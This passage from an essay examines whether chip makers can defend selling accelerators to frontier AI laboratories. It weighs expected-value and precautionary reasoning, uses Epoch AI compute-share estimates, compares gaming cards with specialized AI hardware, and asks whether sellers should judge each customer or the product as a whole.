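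Repeating a small risk also raises the total risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* makes this point about pandemic research, where the risk from one facility in one year is probably low but the total over many facilities and years is much higher. If each of 100 chip sales independently carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

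The most cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If a catastrophe could happen only through this seller's chips, maximin forbids supplying the laboratory, however small p is. Selgelid thinks this goes too far, because maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is and how much people give up to avoid it. Maximin can even recommend the sale if the catastrophe might happen anyway through a competitor's chips. The worst case then includes the catastrophe whatever this seller does, and supplying the laboratory improves that worst case slightly by adding g.

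A milder approach gives very bad outcomes extra weight, which Douglas says the procedure can accommodate. Suppose p is only 0.0003. The expected harm, pL, is then 60, and supplying the laboratory looks worthwhile because the benefit is 100. A person who counted catastrophic losses double would put the expected harm at 120 and refuse. Such caution usually favors refusal, but it could favor the sale if frontier AI would prevent other disasters. Selgelid cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about genetically modified crops, which might cause a disaster or avert a famine.

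A seller might instead give *less* weight to harm that the laboratory would do, on the ground that an accomplice is not the main wrongdoer. Douglas allows for this kind of adjustment too. At half weight, the original expected harm of 200 would count as 100, equal to the benefit. But the laboratory would also produce the benefit. If the seller halved both figures, the harm would still be twice the benefit, and the seller would still have a reason to refuse.

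### Estimates from an interested seller

A company that profits from a sale has a motive to believe that p is small. Fouchier was estimating the danger of his own experiments, and Huang sells the chips whose dangers he dismisses. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but someone else should check their figures. Lipsitch and Galvani ask for an impartial assessment of flu experiments, within an international discussion not dominated by the people who perform or fund them. Critics of a technology can also be biased. Douglas notes that people tend to exaggerate dangers they can easily picture, but also to underestimate harms that affect very large numbers of people.

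Farquhar and colleagues propose that an independent body price the risk of an experiment and charge for it, or that laboratories be required to buy liability insurance. An insurer that set its premiums too low would lose money, so it would have a reason to estimate the risk carefully. In the chip example, a fair premium for supplying the risky use would be 200. The use produces a benefit of only 100, so the seller and the laboratory together could not afford the premium from their gains. If insurers judged the risk to be much smaller and charged 50, the sale could go ahead.

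Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a global pandemic would cost more than even a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, could pay. They suggest capping liability and leaving the most extreme risks to regulators. An insurer has little reason to include losses beyond what it can pay in its premiums, and critics of frontier AI worry most about those losses.

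### Risk for some and benefit for others

A sum of expected values also does not show who gains and who loses. In 2007, poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, in England, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Farquhar and colleagues report that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Economists expect people to take too many risks when others bear the losses. Chip company executives would suffer in a global catastrophe too, but they would bear a tiny part of the total loss, while their companies keep the profit from the sale.

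Selgelid discusses a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks everyone has a right that others not expose them to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving may pass this test, since most people endangered by cars also benefit from driving or riding in them. Selgelid finds the principle too strict, because no worldwide system shares its benefits perfectly, and a small unfairness may be worth accepting for a large gain. In his view, imposing a risk becomes more acceptable as the system becomes fairer.

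A chip company could reply that people who will never own a GPU still gain from medicines discovered using GPUs. This is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but a farmer in a poor country can benefit from those medicines whether or not a frontier laboratory gets its next 20,000 accelerators, so G cancels for her as well. To justify exposing her to the added risk, the company would have to show that she gains enough from that laboratory's work.

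## How much AI computing power goes to training frontier models?

The general-purpose defense rests partly on a claim about how much computing power goes to each use. The best public figures for testing that claim come from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects AI industry data. In September 2026, it published estimates of the computing power that five American laboratories were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts other chips by comparing how many low-precision calculations they can do per second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

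### The five largest laboratories

The estimates below are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch is 90% confident that each range contains the true figure.

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
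| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | |

These figures cover research, training and inference together. They measure the capacity available to each laboratory, including chips that are sometimes idle.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that some of the estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch converted this into chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The result, 1.64 million H100e, was close to the first. SpaceXAI's figure rests mainly on what the company has said about its two data centers near Memphis. Anthropic's depends on a memo to investors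 from OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

For Google and Meta, Epoch had to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. It estimates that Google owned the equivalent of 4.98 million H100s, that 69% of this capacity was running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running capacity. That gives DeepMind 4.98 × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e. Epoch's plausible range for DeepMind's share is 32% to 67%, and it calls its equivalent range for Meta "pretty rough."

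### From laboratories to training runs

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips totaling about 20 million H100e in capacity. Chips take time to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if the delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six. The five laboratories' 6.13 million H100e would be 38% of the higher estimate and 51% of the lower.

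The 51% is probably a little too high, because a longer delay would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. With a six-month delay, the estimates for their laboratories would fall by roughly a fifth by Epoch's method, and the five laboratories' share would be about 47%. If every laboratory were instead at the bottom of its 90% range, the share of 16 million would be 27%, or 55% if every one were at the top. Either extreme is unlikely, because the estimates would all have to be wrong in the same direction. Epoch concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power.

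Much of that capacity went to answering users' questions. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. If the other four laboratories did the same, research and development at all five used 3.06 million H100e, or 19% of the 16 million in operation.

An even split may understate the share that goes to research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Applying a two-thirds research share to Anthropic alone would raise the 19% only to 20%, but applying it to all five laboratories would raise it to about 26%. However, a laboratory's research includes work that few critics fear, such as building video generators, and Epoch does not try to separate this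 from work on the most capable models.

The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, is a much smaller part. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had disclosed their research spending before going public. They estimated the number of calculations in each final run and priced them at typical rental rates. Final runs made up 12.3% of research computing spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies.

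| What one counts | Share if 16 million H100e were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the five laboratories use | 38% | 51% |
| Their research and development, at an even split | 19% | 26% |
| Their final training runs, at 9.6% to 22.6% of that | 2% to 4% | 2% to 6% |

The middle row is the fairest estimate of the disputed use, because frontier training includes the experiments as well as the final run. A supplier would naturally prefer to quote the last row, which leaves the experiments out. The middle row supports Huang's empirical claim, since about four-fifths of AI computing power went to other uses. But a fifth is too large a share to be a fringe use, and a chip supplier could hardly claim never to have thought about it.

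### What fills the rest

Epoch's total of 16 million H100 equivalents covers only AI chips in data centers, so it excludes chips in gaming PCs and the Nintendo Switch. The 62% that the five laboratories did not use is a mixture that Epoch does not attempt to break down fully.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, use a large share of AI computing power. By outside estimates, they used about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025. Google has similar systems for its advertising business. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Many parents would hesitate to call that benign, so a use of chips isn't necessarily harmless just because it isn't frontier training.

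About half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Gemini for companies. Epoch counts the Gemini part under DeepMind and the chips that Anthropic rents under Anthropic. After subtracting the two laboratories' share, Google and Meta had at most 2.7 million H100e running for everything else they do, about a quarter of the 9.9 million H100e outside the five laboratories.

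The remaining 7 million or so belong to everyone else. Smaller companies train and run their own language models, and many businesses run models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. Other models generate images and sound, help study proteins or control robots. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch leaves out of OpenAI's total, and those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity.

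Some of this remainder is frontier training too. Epoch left out the leading Chinese laboratories because it knows less about them, and it is unsure how much Microsoft and Amazon spend on their own frontier models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that about 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Even if Chinese laboratories had used all 2 million for frontier training, which they certainly did not, the 19% would have risen only to about 32%.

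### People, chips and money

Frontier training makes up a much smaller share of chips or people than of computing power. Nvidia made about 10 million of the 20 million AI chips sold by late 2025, while Huang says there are several hundred million Nvidia GPUs. AI chips are therefore at most a few percent of Nvidia's GPUs, and those used for frontier research are less than 1%. The staff of the five laboratories would be a negligible fraction of the number of people who own a GPU.

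Measured by revenue, though, AI is a bigger business for Nvidia than gaming. Patel said Nvidia makes $60 billion a quarter from AI. To match that, the company would have to bring in $800 a year from each of the 300 million people on its gaming platform. A third of them play on a Nintendo Switch, and the whole console costs less than $800.

It is harder to tell how much of the money depends on frontier laboratories, because they mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. In its annual report for the year ending in January 2026, Nvidia says that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia did not give a percentage, but the disclosure shows it knows that at least one laboratory matters to its sales, even when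 that laboratory rents chips through a cloud company.

Industry-wide averages also hide differences between suppliers, and a defense that works for Nvidia may fail for a company with a few very large customers. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Epoch calculates that if these chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity, which is plausible, Anthropic was using about 58% of them. In that case, Amazon could not say that most Trainium2 chips were serving a broad public of small customers, although some of Anthropic's share was running Claude for ordinary users. CoreWeave's two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of its revenue in early 2026, and Epoch says they are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI.

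### The laboratories' share is growing

A seller deciding what to do next year should look at the five laboratories' share of new chips, which is a better guide to how a new chip will be used than their share of all chips. By Epoch's estimates, the laboratories had about 1.46 million H100e in total at the end of 2024. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, so if 16 million H100e were running at the end of that year, about 5.3 million were running at the start. The laboratories' share of the stock therefore rose from about 27% to 38%, and they took 4.7 million of the 10.7 million H100e added during the year, or 44%.

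In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic in particular to keep increasing their share of the world's AI computing power. Each was roughly quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's total was tripling. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion by the end of March, up from $9 billion three months earlier, which gave it money to outbid other customers. The big cloud companies' spending was growing by about 70% a year, too slowly to keep up.

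Epoch illustrated what would happen if this continued. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 0.20 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 0.84 after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%.

Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the result is very sensitive to the growth rates. More recent figures suggest slower growth for both the laboratories and the world. In November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put annual growth in computing spending at four times for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the two laboratories' capacity tripled each year while the world's grew 2.5 times, their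 share would rise from 20% to about 50% in five years.

Spending also measures capacity imperfectly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was buying some of its computing on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, so part of the increase came from higher prices. Some of the capacity also came from SpaceX, another of the five laboratories. In May Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100e, which raised Anthropic's share without changing the total for the five.

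Once the laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be possible only if AI were dramatically speeding up economic growth. For now, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that a shortage of money is unlikely to stop the laboratories first. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

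Training's share of the world's AI computing may not rise even if the laboratories' share does. In 2024 OpenAI spent almost three times as much on computing for research and development as on inference, but by 2025 the two were about equal. If OpenAI and Anthropic eventually had 80% of the world's AI computing and used a quarter of it for research, their research would take 20% of the total, about what all five laboratories' research takes now. Judged by that share alone, the general-purpose defense would look as strong as it does today.

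But the amount of computing power used for training can grow greatly even if its share of the total stays the same. Research and development fell from about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing to half in a single year, yet the computing power used for it roughly tripled, from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100 equivalents. If frontier training is dangerous, the danger presumably depends on how much of it there is and how people conduct it, not on how many other chips are used for things like recommending videos.

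### Does inference pay for the next model?

Counting inference as benign may be too generous to suppliers, because laboratories use the money they earn from it to help pay for training. The size of that contribution has changed quickly. In 2024 OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and spent $1.8 billion running its models. That left $1.9 billion towards the $5 billion it spent on computing for research, so investors must have paid for most of the research. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion exceeded its operating expenses by almost $1 billion. In the third quarter it made a small operating loss, with revenue of $17 billion and expenses of $17.5 billion. People who pay to use Claude for benign tasks, such as checking a spreadsheet, now help fund the next Claude to a greater extent than ChatGPT's early subscribers funded its successors.

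Still, if helping to fund frontier training were enough to make a use risky, very few uses would count as benign. Google's advertising business helps pay for DeepMind, so the recommender systems behind it would count as risky too. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so even a teenager buying a graphics card would be contributing to frontier training. Critics need a test that distinguishes the teenager's purchase from a training cluster, and this one does not. In terms of moral cooperation, buying a product that helps fund training is a much more remote contribution than supplying the machines used for it.

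Inference and training are hard to separate. A laboratory that controls its chips can move them from answering customers to training a model, so a seller cannot assume that chips bought for inference will only be used for it. Some inference is also part of making the next model. Laboratories run finished models to generate training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, consists largely of inference. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents to write code, and Epoch AI finds that the value of this use has recently been doubling about every month. All of this inference belongs with frontier training, but published figures do not always show how a company has classified it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how laboratories allocate their computing, which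 would help suppliers as well as the public.

Whether inference for outside customers counts as part of the risky use depends on what a supplier can refuse. If the supplier must either serve the whole laboratory or refuse it entirely, refusing would also deprive the laboratory's customers, so their inference and its benefits belong in the same calculation as the training. In the earlier invented example, the risky use brought benefits worth 100 and expected harm worth 200, so refusing was better. Suppose that 150 of the 900 in benign value came from people who used this laboratory's models and could get nothing similar elsewhere. Supplying the laboratory would then bring benefits of 250 against the same harm of 200, so the sale would be worthwhile. A critic who counts customers' inference as part of the risky use therefore makes that use look larger, but also easier to justify.

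## Are the newest AI chips still general-purpose products?

Epoch AI's estimates convert every AI chip into H100-equivalents, which makes the totals easy to add up but obscures how much the chips differ. Huang's figure of a billion GPU owners obscures even more, because he counts gaming cards and data-center chips as the same kind of product. They were once nearly the same, but if they no longer are, a company that sells data-center chips to AI laboratories may not be entitled to defend those sales by pointing to people who play games on a different product.

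### From graphics card to accelerator

To draw one frame of a game, a computer works out the color of millions of pixels, using much the same calculation for each. Engineers therefore gave graphics cards many small processing units that work at the same time. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that let people use those units for other kinds of arithmetic. Astronomers, for example, wrote GENGA, a program that simulates planet formation on graphics cards. According to *Terrestrial planet formation in the era of GPU computing* (2026), gaming cards at first had as much computing power as Nvidia's professional cards for data centers. A gamer and an astronomer could buy the same card, so the general-purpose defense applied to it well.

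Neural networks, the models behind modern AI, suit the same hardware because they multiply large tables of numbers, and a processor can calculate each entry in the result separately. In 2012, researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two gaming cards. Nvidia later added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply tables of numbers.

Games, science and AI need different levels of precision. A double-precision number (FP64) uses 64 bits to record about 16 decimal digits, while a four-bit number can take at most 16 values. Many simulations need the extra digits because each step starts from the last one's result, so rounding errors build up. Rounding does much less harm in a neural network, since each output depends on thousands of products and no single one matters much. Low-precision circuits are smaller, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip. Gaming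 cards lost most of their double-precision speed years ago because games hardly need it.

### A gaming card and three AI machines

The table compares the top card in Nvidia's current gaming series with three machines for AI. The figures come from Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*, Nvidia's specifications for its Vera Rubin rack, Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, and *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

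| | RTX 5090 gaming card | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Google TPU 8t superpod | Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips working as one machine | 1 | 72 | 9,600 | 144 |
| Memory per chip | 32 GB | 288 GB | about 210 GB | 144 GB |
| Total memory | 32 GB | 20.7 TB | 2,000 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Low-precision speed, in petaflops | 3.4 | 3,600 | 121,000 | 362 |
| Display outputs | 4 | none | none | none |

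The makers quote speeds for different number formats, so the speed row indicates scale but does not rank the chips. The TPU 8t is also newer than the rest. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists it as coming soon, while its predecessor, Ironwood, is on general sale and is linked in groups of 9,216 chips.

Memory matters because chips have to hold a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, and keep reading them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 GB. Holding it would take 16 gaming cards but only two Rubin GPUs. A Rubin GPU can also read its memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, about eleven times the speed listed for the gaming card in Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*.

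Chips that train a model together must constantly combine their results, so slow links leave them idle. Each Rubin GPU exchanges data with the others in its rack at 3 terabytes a second over a connection called NVLink. *GeForce RTX 5080*, Nvidia's page for a slightly cheaper gaming card, lists four monitor sockets but no NVLink. People can still connect gaming cards through an ordinary computer, but the links are much slower. People can't play games on a Rubin GPU by plugging in a monitor, because it has no socket for one.

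### The cut in double precision

Gamers had their own cards, so they weren't affected when Nvidia built data-center chips without display outputs, but scientists had been buying the data-center chips and had more to lose. Nvidia's GB200 rack, with 72 Blackwell GPUs, performs 2,880 trillion double-precision (FP64) calculations a second. The GB300 rack, with 72 of the later Blackwell Ultra GPUs, performs 100 trillion, about 96.5% fewer. Its four-bit speed is 1,080 petaflops, up by half from the GB200's 720. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* confirms that the four-bit gain came at the expense of other formats, including FP64.

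Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, gives an example of how this affects simulations. Programs that model heat or fluids often update each point on a grid from its own value and those of its six neighbors, which takes about half a calculation per byte read. Blackwell Ultra's memory supplies 8 trillion bytes a second, enough for 4 trillion calculations, but the chip can do only 1.3 trillion in double precision. The earlier Blackwell has equally fast memory and can do all 4 trillion.

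Scientists can recover some of the loss by emulation, which means building a precise result out of many rough calculations. One method uses remainders. To multiply 17 by 23, it divides each number by 7, 8 and 9 and keeps the remainders, which are 3, 1 and 8 for 17 and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. It multiplies these in pairs to get 6, 7 and 40, then replaces the 40 with 4, its remainder after division by 9. The only whole number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) that leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4 is 391, the correct answer. These multiplications all involve small numbers, which AI chips handle extremely fast.

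People disagree about how much scientific computing can rely on emulation. Matsuoka, who directs a Japanese supercomputing center, argues that it can handle most of the computation in many kinds of simulation. His argument rests largely on a mathematical model of the chips, which has yet to be fully checked against measurements, and he concedes that some calculations remain slow, notably the three-dimensional Fourier transform. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) tested emulation in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. On Blackwell Ultra, it multiplied very large tables nearly 70 times as fast as the chip's own double-precision circuits, and faster than the earlier Blackwell could without emulation. But ten of the eleven scientific programs and benchmarks they examined do not consist mainly of such multiplications, and they estimate that emulation suits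 less than 10% of scientific computing.

They work for AMD, which sells a rival chip for science, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. But even on Matsuoka's account, scientists must rewrite programs to regain speed that an earlier chip provided without any effort. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026) describes how university computing centers must balance AI hardware against conventional scientific hardware.

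Nvidia has since restored most of the double-precision speed. The Vera Rubin rack performs 2,400 trillion double-precision calculations a second, about 17% fewer than the GB200. The cut in Blackwell Ultra therefore shows that Nvidia was willing to put AI ahead of scientific users in one product, but not that it has abandoned them.

### A scale of specificity

A product can be more or less general, and four questions help to place it on a scale:

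1. Who asked for the design?
2. What does the product do worse in exchange?
3. Who else could use it?
4. How does the maker market it?

We can tell whose needs the engineers had in mind by looking at who asked for the design. Google developed its 2026 TPUs with Google DeepMind, and Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says it set the network's speed by working out what training a trillion-parameter model requires. Google would naturally consult its own laboratory, but Anthropic also rents TPUs, and a network fast enough for the next Gemini model would also suit Anthropic's next Claude model.

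A product's weaknesses are harder to misrepresent than its strengths, because a company that removes useful circuits risks losing the customers who wanted them. Blackwell Ultra is a clear example of such a removal. Amazon's Trainium3 may be another, since AWS quotes its speeds for numbers of up to 32 bits but not for double precision (64-bit).

Marketing is weaker evidence. AMD (2026) divides its newest chips by buyer, offering the MI455X for "frontier AI" and the MI430X for science and government-backed AI. Vahdat writes that the TPU 8t is "built to reduce the frontier model development cycle from months to weeks." But a company may use the word "frontier" to flatter ordinary customers, and could drop it without changing the chip. The details of an advertisement can be stronger evidence. When Nvidia says that Vera Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs for training as Blackwell, its example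 is a model with ten trillion parameters, trained in a month on 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hardly anyone except a frontier laboratory would train a model that size.

The general-purpose defense depends most on who else could use a product, because it is about actual uses rather than the designers' hopes. If engineers designed a chip at a laboratory's request but hospitals bought most of the units, the hospitals' use would still count. The other questions help show what a seller knew and whether it shaped the product around the disputed use.

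The RTX 5090 is at the general end of the scale. AMD's MI430X is designed for a narrower group of buyers but serves both simulation and AI. Blackwell Ultra and Trainium3 are more specialized, because they are built for AI at the expense of other work. The TPU 8t is more specialized still, because Google designed it for large-scale training. All of them have uses besides weapons, unlike the Indian iron that smiths used only for weapons.

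### "Built for AI" is not "built for frontier training"

A supplier can concede that these chips are for AI and reply that AI includes much more than frontier training. Google DeepMind used TPUs to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Google Cloud's customers include Nuro, which trains driving software on TPUs, and Lightricks, which trains models that generate video. Amazon's Trainium customers include Anthropic, but also the gene-editing company Metagenomi and the electronics maker Ricoh, according to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025).

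This reply also makes the loss of double precision less important. A conventional weather forecast simulates the atmosphere step by step, while GraphCast learned patterns from past weather and, like other neural networks, can use low-precision arithmetic. If scientists replace some of their simulations with models of this kind, a chip that runs simulations poorly may still be useful for science. *Ascend to Science* (2026) cites physicists who simulated magnets on TPUs, so some traditional simulations can run on AI chips too.

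The size of a machine also doesn't determine what it is for. Noetra, a Japanese company, plans to use 27,500 Rubin GPUs for a national project on "physical AI," or AI for robots and other machines. That is more than the 20,000 accelerators a frontier laboratory ordered in the earlier example.

Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs in groups of four, which it recommends for scientific simulation. The same chip can therefore be part of a fairly general product or a more specialized one, depending on how many chips the maker connects and with what network. For example, a protein laboratory might want four Rubin GPUs, but few could use 9,600 TPUs as a single machine.

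The reply that these chips are for AI in general refutes the claim that they have no substantial use except frontier training. But it is a narrower defense than the original, because a supplier who makes it can cite only the people who use AI, and no longer everyone who owns a graphics card.

### Separate chips for inference

On April 22, 2026, Google announced separate chips for training and inference, the TPU 8t and TPU 8i. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* says this was the first time the TPU program had shipped two distinct designs. Nvidia now offers racks of Groq 3 chips that work alongside Vera Rubin to speed up inference.

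Amazon followed on December 1 with Trainium3SR, which pairs a Trainium3 with a new memory-heavy chip (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly means fetching numbers from memory. Trainium3 handles the prompt and the new chip handles the writing. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system.

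Chips that can run finished models but not train new ones might strengthen the suppliers' defense, because their makers have a much better claim to be serving the people who draft letters and check code. Suppliers would also no longer have to serve a whole laboratory or refuse it entirely. If a supplier could sell a laboratory only these inference chips, the laboratory's customers would keep their benefits, and the supplier could judge the training separately.

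Specialized inference chips are easier for their makers to defend, but they make training chips harder to defend. When one chip does both jobs, a supplier can say that it does not know which job a customer will use it for. Once customers can buy a better chip for inference, an order for thousands of training chips is stronger evidence that the buyer plans to train models. Training chips also lose some of their benign uses as inference moves to other chips.

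Inference chips can even help with training indirectly. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 general AI chips and uses half of them for inference. If it buys inference chips to take over that work, it can move 50,000 chips to training and double its research computing. The supplier might answer that buying more general chips would have achieved the same thing. This is true, but once inference chips do all the inference, buying more of them adds nothing to training, whereas the laboratory can always train on more general chips.

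All this assumes that inference chips cannot train models, but some products sold for inference can. Vahdat says that both of Google's new designs can run various workloads. Google Cloud recommends the TPU 8i for answering users and for the later stages of making a model, known as post-training, which include reinforcement learning. Trainium3SR contains a Trainium3, which Amazon sells for training. A supplier should get credit for selling an inference chip only to the extent that the chip is unsuited to training.

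### Which benign uses can each product claim?

A seller can defend a product by citing the benign uses that people make of it or could readily make of it, but not the benign uses of another product just because both are GPUs or come from the same company.

| Product | Benign uses it can claim | Benign uses it cannot borrow |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Games, graphics, small AI models | Large-scale AI, most double-precision simulation |
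| AMD MI430X | Scientific simulation and AI | Games |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | AI of many kinds, some simulation | Games |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, Amazon Trainium3 | AI of many kinds | Games, most double-precision simulation |
| Google TPU 8t | Large-scale training of many kinds of model, some inference | Games, most double-precision simulation, small AI projects that don't need a superpod |

Nvidia might object that its gaming cards and data-center chips share technology as well as a name. The RTX 5090 uses the Blackwell architecture, as do many of the company's data-center chips, and CUDA programs run on both. Money from AI could therefore pay for research that improves gaming cards, in which case gamers would benefit from sales to AI laboratories.

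This is possible, but some recent reports suggest otherwise. *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* (Tom's Hardware) cites an unconfirmed report that the company stopped making the card to concentrate on data-center and professional GPUs. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a leaker's claim that gamers may wait until then for the next series. If the reports are right, AI customers are taking manufacturing capacity that would otherwise go to gaming cards. Nvidia would need to show that gamers gain more from the shared research than they lose in supply.

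Without that evidence, Nvidia can cite its billion GPU owners to defend selling gaming cards, but not to defend selling a Vera Rubin rack. The relevant comparison for the rack is with other uses of AI computing, roughly a fifth of which went to frontier research and development at the end of 2025.

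## Should a seller judge the product or each customer?

At the end of 2025, roughly four-fifths of AI computing power was used for something other than frontier research, so even a company that sells only AI chips can say that most uses of its product are benign. But if it has signed a contract to equip a frontier laboratory, most of the chips sold under that contract may go to frontier research. Both statements can be true because the first describes all of the company's sales and the second describes only one.

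A seller can assess a sale at the product level, by the whole range of ways people use the product, or at the customer level, by what this buyer is likely to do with it. The general-purpose defense relies on product-level assessment, so a seller who uses it needs a reason for choosing that level.

### A gaming card and a training cluster

Suppose a stranger asks a shop assistant for one RTX 5090. The assistant knows nothing else about the customer, so the best evidence of how he will use the card is that buyers of such cards usually play games on them. The assistant may reasonably sell it without asking questions, which would achieve little because the customer could lie and one card adds almost nothing to frontier training.

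Suppose a chip company agrees to supply 300,000 accelerators to a laboratory that has announced it will train a more capable model. The company knows the buyer's name, the size of the order and its stated purpose. What most buyers do is now poor evidence about this one, just as the average for a patient's age is a poor guide to treatment once the doctor has his blood test.

The size of an order alone can be stronger evidence about a customer than the figures for the product as a whole. Suppose a chip company has a million customers, ten of which are frontier laboratories. Nine of the ten have ordered more than 100,000 chips, and so have three of the other 999,990 customers. A customer picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a frontier laboratory, but one that has ordered more than 100,000 chips has a 9 in 12 chance, or 75%. If the customer has also said that the chips are for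 training, the company has little need for the calculation, and the Mishnah's rule on stated purposes would apply.

Helping some people doesn't ordinarily give someone permission to endanger others. A surgeon who has saved fifty patients may not operate drunk on the next one. The same objection applies to a supplier who might treat the benign majority as a benefit to weigh against the risk, rather than as evidence about the buyer. A hospital that uses GPUs to read scans benefits whether or not a laboratory gets its cluster, which is why the benign uses canceled out of the expected-value comparison.

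Judging each customer separately can also miss harm. Each motorist who bought leaded gasoline added a trivial amount of lead to the air, so a refiner who considered them one at a time would never have found a customer to refuse, even though the total was harmful. Sellers of gaming cards would be in a similar position if people ever pooled enough cards to train a frontier model. A seller who looked at each invoice separately could also miss a laboratory that placed a thousand small orders. Sellers should therefore add up everything each customer gets and also watch the combined effect of all their sales of the product.

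### Sales that a seller cannot separate

A sensible rule is to judge the smallest set of sales the seller can accept or refuse separately. That set is the contract for the 300,000 accelerators, but it is the whole product line for gaming cards sold over the counter, because the shop can't tell one buyer from another.

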